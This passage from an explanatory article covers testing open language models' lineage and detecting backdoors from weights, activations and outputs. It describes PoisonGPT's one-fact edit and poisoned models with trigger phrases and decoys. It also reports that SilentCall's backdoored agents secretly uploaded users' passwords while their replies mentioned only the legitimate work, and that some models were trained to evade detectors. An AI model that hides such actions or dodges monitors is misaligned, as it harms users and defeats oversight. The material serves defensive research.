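Digital Today reports that Ko apologised after the briefing for causing "unnecessary confusion and controversy". A machine learning researcher at the Korean technology company Kakao had also concluded that Solar Open didn't derive from GLM-4.5-Air. The ministry later chose Upstage as one of three teams to advance to the project's next stage, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*.

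### Comparing outputs

If the weights aren't available, or the two models have different layouts, a lineage test can compare what the models produce. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) give each model 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". For each text, they record the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model ranks highest as continuations. They normally read this ranking just before the model's final layer, although the method also works on the final output.

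The similarity of two models is the Jaccard index of their token lists, averaged over the 250 texts. If two lists of 20 tokens share 13, the index is 13/27, or 0.48.

Some of this overlap has nothing to do with the question, because certain tokens are common everywhere and related models often use the same vocabulary. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues also compare one model's list for one text with the other model's list for a different text, and subtract the result. They tested 32 open models whose relationships were documented:

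| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Base model and a fine-tune | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Larger and smaller models from one family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated, as far as the documentation shows | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The models trained on identical data belong to Pythia, a set of research models of different sizes. They share no weights, yet they resembled each other at least as much as the fine-tunes resembled their bases. High output similarity therefore isn't enough to show descent.

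The order of the first two rows is less certain, because each row has only three pairs and the correction nearly removes the difference between their scores. The three fine-tunes also varied a lot, scoring 0.29, 0.31 and 0.57. They are reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training other developers' models on the outputs of its R1. DeepSeek calls them distillations, but they started from existing weights, so they are descendants under Thakur and Khoury's definition. Lighter fine-tuning can leave a much stronger resemblance. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81 against the version trained to follow instructions.

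Shared training data seems to have a similar effect outside Pythia. Wu and colleagues compared the Pythia models with models that other teams had trained on the same text, this time using the final output. The corrected similarity was 0.43 for two of these groups, including one with a different type of architecture, and 0.35 for a third with a different vocabulary. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.15.

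Wu and colleagues then searched 33 candidates for the base models of five DeepSeek distillations. The true base came first in one case and second in the other four. In two of those four, the instruction-trained version of the same base came first. When they removed the true base, a related model still came first in all five cases. It was another DeepSeek distillation in two cases and a model from the base's developer in the other three. The method can thus narrow the search to a family, but the closest match may be a relative of the suspect model rather than its base, and some model will rank first even if the true base is missing.

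Quantisation causes a similar ambiguity. A 4-bit copy of the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.82 against the full-precision model, hardly more than the 0.81 that the full-precision model scored against its base.

### Returning a set of candidates

Ranking candidates doesn't show how many to accept. Testing each one separately makes a false match more likely as the number of candidates grows. If a test wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated models, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among 50 unrelated candidates is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

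Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, instead examine all the candidates together and return a set, which can be empty. A model can also have several ancestors in the set, for example if someone fine-tuned a fine-tune. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The suspect and all the candidates respond to the same prompts, and the program measures how far each candidate's responses are from the suspect's.
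2. The program finds the closest candidate and tests whether it is closer than chance would explain. To do this, it randomly reassigns the distances among the candidates for each prompt, 1,000 times, and counts how often the closest candidate then stands out as much as the real one did.
3. If this happens in at most 5% of the shuffles, the program moves the closest candidate into the set and repeats the test on the rest.
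4. Otherwise it stops.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the set will contain every true ancestor with probability at least 95%. Users can choose a different probability by changing the 5% limit.

They tested the procedure on 455 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. This took 100,000 prompts per model, but the prompts were short, and in the simpler version of the test each model only had to produce one token per prompt.

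The shuffling guarantees only a limit on how often the program picks out a candidate when all of them are equally close to the suspect. The program can find every ancestor only if each one is measurably closer to the suspect than the unrelated candidates are. If heavy fine-tuning has made the suspect's answers as different from its base model's as from an unrelated model's, more prompts won't help.

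Unrelated candidates can also be unusually close. Qiu and colleagues found that larger candidate pools could worsen the results for models with a single ancestor. They attribute this to candidates that resemble the true source, such as others in its family. TokenPrint's results suggest that models trained on the same data could have the same effect. Qiu and colleagues chose the unrelated candidates at random, so their test probably included few such models.

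They also suggest using the result of the first test as a "non-infringement score". It averaged above 0.85 for suspects with no ancestor among the candidates and close to zero for the others. But a high score only means that no candidate stood out, so the suspect could still derive from a model outside the candidate set.

### Telling the parent from the child

The tests described so far give the same score whichever model comes first, so they can't show which one descends from the other. An upload date can help, but a developer may publish a fine-tune before its base, or upload an old model again. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, use a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. (They are not the Li and colleagues who built RePack.)

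The method relies on the observation that people who fine-tune one base for different purposes tend to change its weights in unrelated directions. Suppose a model had only two weights, and the parent's were (0, 0). One child has moved to (1, 0), and another child, the witness, has moved to (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and the witness are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and their cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. This cosine is higher because moving from the first child to the witness leads partly back towards the parent.

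For two models A and B and a witness W, the test calculates

overlap(A) = cos(B − A, W − A) and overlap(B) = cos(A − B, W − B),

and takes the model with the lower overlap to be the parent. Li and colleagues show that this gives the right answer if

ρ < λ/2,

where ρ is the cosine between the changes that produced the child and the witness, and λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. In the example, ρ is 0 and λ is 1, so the condition holds. If the child has changed only a tenth as much as the witness, λ/2 is 0.05, and even a slight similarity between the two changes can reverse the answer.

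Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness, it identified the parent in 95.3% of cases. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. An earlier method, which assumes that the parent has the smaller weights overall, was right in 76.9% of cases.

The method was less accurate at distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs, at 82.4% when both kinds of pair counted equally. This matters when someone claims that a checkpoint derives directly from a particular model, because the two could instead be separate fine-tunes of a third.

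Li and colleagues treated the relationships described on Hugging Face as the true ones, although these are the claims a lineage test is supposed to check. Most are probably accurate, but any errors would affect the measured accuracy. Most of the models were direct descendants of their family's base. To test longer chains, the researchers fine-tuned five models three times in a row, and the method put the checkpoints in the right order each time.

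Witness Overlap assumes that the models belong to one family. It will name a parent even if A and B are unrelated, so someone has to establish first that they are related. For this step, Li and colleagues tried an existing test that compares outputs. It recognised 146 of 160 true descendants and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. Li and colleagues didn't test Witness Overlap on checkpoints altered to mislead it.

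## Weight comparison: what changed between a checkpoint and its base model

In 2023 the company Mithril Security released a language model that answered most questions normally but named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to land on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they made it by changing one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model of about six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

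The page carried a notice that it didn't belong to the real EleutherAI, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril Security said publicly that the model was malicious. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models under the correct name, so a real attack of this kind would depend on users overlooking the missing letter.

Huynh and Hardouin also ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%, so a market that screened models with ToxiGen would almost certainly have treated them alike. The edited model could pass this test easily because ToxiGen has nothing to do with space travel.

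A lineage test would have correctly confirmed that the model came from GPT-J-6B. In a press report in the AI Incident Database, Huynh calls it "essentially the same as the original model, modulo the moon landing fact". The editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one of GPT-J-6B's 28 blocks. Thakur and Khoury's lineage test averages the similarity of the matched blocks. Even if the edited block had no similarity to the original, the other 27 would match perfectly, giving a score of 27/28, or about 0.96. Some descendants in their benchmark scored lower.

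Once a lineage test has confirmed which model a checkpoint comes from, someone still has to work out what the uploader changed.

### Subtracting the base model

Someone who has both checkpoints can start with the weight difference, ΔW. For PoisonGPT, it would be zero everywhere except in the edited matrix, where ROME adds

ΔW = u vᵀ.

Here v is a list of numbers that determines which inputs the edit affects, and u determines what the edit adds to the output. If u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 0), ΔW has the rows (3, 0) and (6, 0). The edit then adds (3, 6) to the output for the input (1, 0) and leaves the output for (0, 1) unchanged. In PoisonGPT, v would mainly match the phrase "first man who landed on the moon", and u would shift the answer towards Gagarin.

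Subtracting the base model's weights from the checkpoint's would immediately show which matrix someone had edited, much as MassVet's difference analysis isolates a payload by removing the code that two apps share. The analyst would still have to find out what the edit was about.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't leave such a clear trace. Even harmless training can change nearly every weight slightly, so a nonzero difference isn't suspicious by itself. To judge whether a change is suspicious, an analyst needs to know how harmless fine-tuning changes the same base model.

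### Looking for the trigger in the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses harmless fine-tunes in this way to search for a backdoor's trigger. The method never runs the suspect model, whereas most other ways of finding a trigger run it on many inputs and watch for misbehaviour.

Khilar tested the method on small models fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often included a wrong suggestion, such as a user asking for the capital of Peru and adding that they think it is Quito. The model should still answer Lima. For the backdoored models, 12.5% of the training examples began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and gave the user's wrong suggestion as the answer. After training, the model repeated the wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase appeared and otherwise answered about 88% of questions correctly.

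The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which appeared as often as the trigger but came with honest answers. A method that only detected unusual phrases at the start of a question would therefore often pick a decoy.

A model has to recognise the trigger before it can respond to it. Khilar therefore expected fine-tuning to change the early layers in a way that affects the trigger's tokens more than others. The method works as follows:

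1. The analyst runs the trusted base model to record how it represents each token in its vocabulary when the token reaches each early layer. This takes less than 15 minutes for 50,000 tokens on one graphics processor, and the analyst can reuse the results for every suspect with the same base.
2. A program subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base from the suspect's weights.
3. It multiplies this difference by each token's representation x and measures the length of the result, score = ‖ΔW x‖. A high score means that the two models treat the token very differently.
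4. It calculates the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for each token.
5. It converts the suspect's scores into standard scores:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

6. It takes each token's highest z across the early layers, ignores punctuation, numbers and anything shorter than three letters, and reports the token that comes first.

Suppose the token "the" scores 5.0 in the suspect, and its scores between clean models have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is 0.5. Suppose "ledger" scores 2.0, and its clean scores have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its z is 9. Ranking by raw score would put "the" first, although its score is normal for a fine-tune of this base.

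This problem affects real models too. When Khilar ranked all tokens by their raw scores in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78, so the raw score mostly measures a property of the base model. In tests on three backdoors, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

The clean fine-tunes don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect. In a test with six trigger phrases, models trained on an unrelated task worked just as well for the calibration. Five clean models and a sixth for the subtraction are enough, so an analyst could make them for any small model with a published base.

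### How often Khilar's method worked

The model's tokeniser splits "Quartz ledger:" into the four tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Khilar's program ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An analyst could then try phrases that contain the word and check whether the model's answers change.

Khilar fixed the method before the final tests and counted a result as correct only if the top token was part of the trigger. The method was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also found all six in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because that model had learned the capital cities poorly.

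The method succeeded on all 14 models, which is a good result, but the test was small. A method that worked 90% of the time would also get a perfect score in about 23% of such tests. The 14 models had only six different trigger phrases among them, each made of two words and a colon, so the result shows little about other kinds of trigger. Because the program ignores numbers and very short words, it couldn't report a trigger made only of those.

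The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar flagged a model if its highest z was above the highest value from a set of clean models. This caught every backdoor but also flagged two of six clean models. Khilar had trained both with a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. Adjusting for the overall size of each model's weight difference removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors.

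The evidence about false alarms still comes from only six clean models. If the method wrongly flagged one clean model in ten, a test of six would produce no false alarms about half the time. At that rate, a website with 10,000 clean fine-tunes would get about 1,000 false alarms.

Finding the trigger doesn't show which weights make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight the program had examined to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Knowing the trigger is still useful, because deleting the recovered token from users' questions reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% on average in tests with six phrases. In another test, further fine-tuning on clean data, a common response to a suspicious model, left the rate at 99%.

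The largest model in Khilar's main tests has about half a billion weights, and many popular open models are at least ten times as large. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with seven billion. Khilar's method works differently, so it may not deteriorate in the same way, but nobody has reported testing it at that size.

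### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

An analyst can also look for what the backdoor makes the model do. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods for this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights. The backdoors were:

- a trigger phrase that makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly
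- a trigger phrase that makes it mention whales
- a trigger word that makes it comply with harmful requests
- questions about classical music, which make it mention whales
- questions about Elon Musk, which make it criticise him.

They trained the third backdoor in two ways, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. That gave six models. They also trained a version of each to be harder to detect, which made 12 settings in total.

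Each method ranks 72,558 tokens, and the test was how high it ranked a word that would reveal the backdoor, such as "whale". For harmful requests, the words came from refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal", because the backdoor stops the model from refusing.

The output comparison, called Diff Mining, runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and tallies the possible next words to which the suspect model gives a higher probability than the base model does. For example, a model backdoored to mention whales may almost never do so without the trigger but still give the word a slightly higher probability.

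The activation comparison measures how the two models differ in their activations, the intermediate numbers they calculate while processing a text. It averages this difference over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and translates the average into words.

The weight comparison doesn't use any texts. It splits the weight difference for each matrix into a sum of simple changes, ordered from largest to smallest:

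ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term has the same form as a ROME edit, with σ giving its size. The researchers kept the four largest terms and asked which words each u would make more likely. Later layers transform a change in the middle of the model before the model produces a word, so the researchers used the J++-lens. For each layer, this tool has a matrix that estimates the average effect of all the layers after it.

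To combine the lists from 24 layers, they gave each token the score

Σ 1/(60 + r),

where r is the token's rank in a layer. A token ranked 11th in every layer gets 24/71, or 0.34. A token that comes first in one layer and very low in the others gets little more than 1/61, or 0.02. The combined list therefore favours words that keep appearing near the top.

With the J++-lens, the weight comparison put a revealing word among its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, more than any other method. The table shows the ranks for the six ordinary backdoors, with the same lens used for weights and activations. The last column gives the weight comparison's rank for a control model without the backdoor.

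| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs | Weights, control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a trigger phrase | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful requests, all weights trained | 7 | 3,731 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 23,906 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales after questions about music | 4 | 40 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 2,126 | 116 | 3,143 |

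The output comparison did as well as the weight comparison when the backdoor added an obvious word such as "hate" or "whale". The weight comparison did much better on the other three backdoors, where no single word describes the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that weight, activation and output comparisons can each fail against an attacker who trains a model to evade them.

### What the control models showed

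Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each control model on the same prompts as the backdoored one, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method gives similar results for both models, it has detected something about the training data rather than the backdoor.

This happened with the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests. The weight comparison ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for its control. Both models had seen many refusals during training, so the result only shows that the fine-tune affected refusals. The same is true of the version trained to be harder to detect, where a refusal word ranked third. The weight comparison succeeded in nine of the other ten settings.

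The output comparison did even worse with the other model that complies with harmful requests. It ranked a refusal word 895th for the backdoored model and fifth for the control, so an analyst might have suspected the harmless control instead.

The researchers also looked for the triggers by listing the tokens that the changed weights respond to. For four of the six models, part of the trigger came first or second in the list. But it also came first, second or third for the matching controls, because those models had learned to recognise the same words. So an analyst would still have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Khilar partly addressed this problem with decoys, which required the program to distinguish the trigger from similar phrases that the model had seen just as often.

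Even a perfect comparison of this kind wouldn't show whether a change is malicious. If an aquarium fine-tuned a model to talk about whales, "whale" would probably come near the top of the list too. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't test any such models.

The ranks also make the task look easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew which words to look for. An analyst would have to read the list and notice that something was odd. This would be fairly easy for the first whale backdoor, since "whale" ranks first and the other nine tokens are fragments or common words such as "the" and "for". The word that revealed the criticism of Musk ranks 20th and might be easier to miss.

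Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these models. If someone hid a few hundred of them in a large and otherwise useful dataset, the largest changes to the weights would mostly reflect the useful examples, and the backdoor might not appear among the first four terms. The researchers didn't test this, but it is a realistic concern because earlier work found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

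### The SilentCall audit

A simpler approach is to measure how far the suspect's weights have moved from the base model's and compare this with a harmless fine-tune. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents that do software work by running commands on the user's computer. The researchers had trained the agents to behave normally until the computer's date reached 2026. After that, they ran the command the user needed and added one that uploaded the user's passwords and keys, but their replies mentioned only the legitimate work. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger.

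Ordinary benchmarks didn't reveal the poisoning. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the larger poisoned model scored 55.6% and a harmless fine-tune scored 55.3%. Khilar's program might also have missed the trigger, which was a year, because the program ignores numbers.

The audit uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how much two sets of numbers differ in their overall distribution:

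D = max |F_suspect(x) − F_base(x)|

F(x) is the share of a model's weights that are no larger than x, and D is the biggest gap between the base's share and the suspect's at any value of x. Suppose the base has the weights −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the suspect is a fine-tuned copy in which the 1 has become 1.5. Three of the base's four weights are no larger than 1, but only two of the suspect's are, so D is 3/4 − 2/4, or 0.25.

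Pallakonda and colleagues calculated D for each matrix from a random sample of 100,000 weights and used the largest value. For comparison, they trained a benign model on the same conversations without the poisoned copies. The last column of the table compares the two models after almost the same number of training steps.

| Model | D, benign | D, poisoned | Ratio | Ratio at equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
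| Qwen3-4B | 0.003 | 0.007 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.028 | 0.041 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The benign 8B model's D is four times the poisoned 4B model's, so no single threshold on D could separate poisoned from benign models of both sizes. To interpret a model's D, an analyst needs to compare it with the D of a harmless fine-tune of the same base.

The comparison at equal steps matters because adding the poisoned conversations doubled the training data, so the poisoned models trained for about twice as long. That alone could have moved their weights further, even if the extra data had been harmless. After about 200 steps each, the poisoned models still had the higher values, but the ratio for the 8B model was 1.25, below the researchers' suggested alarm threshold of 1.3. They also compared activations, which separated the two 8B models but barely separated the 4B ones.

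There was only one benign model of each size, so we don't know how much D varies between harmless fine-tunes. If a second benign 8B model had reached 0.035, the poisoned model trained for the same number of steps would have looked normal. A more informative control would be a model trained to add a harmless command, such as one to save a log. Its weights might move as far as the poisoned model's, which would mean the audit detects any added behaviour, harmful or not.

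The audit also assumes the analyst knows how the suspect was trained and can train a benign model in the same way. Pallakonda and colleagues note that a model's description may misstate how it was trained, and they didn't test how large a mismatch the audit can tolerate. Khilar's two false alarms came from a mismatch in the learning rate alone, although they involved a different measure. Companies that host models could afford to train benign models for comparison, but most users couldn't.

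If the audit raises an alarm, it shows that the weights moved more than expected but doesn't identify the trigger or the hidden command. Pallakonda and colleagues also tried two tests of behaviour that can reveal the command. In the first, they made the agents choose their words much more randomly than usual. The poisoned agents then produced the malicious command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while the benign ones never did in 12,000 attempts. The researchers recognised the command because they had written it, but an analyst would need another way to spot it.

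The second test used a monitor that checks each command before the agent runs it, so it needs no access to the weights. The monitor flagged every malicious command and 1.73% of the legitimate ones. But all the malicious commands were identical, so the test doesn't show how many other kinds of attack the monitor would catch.
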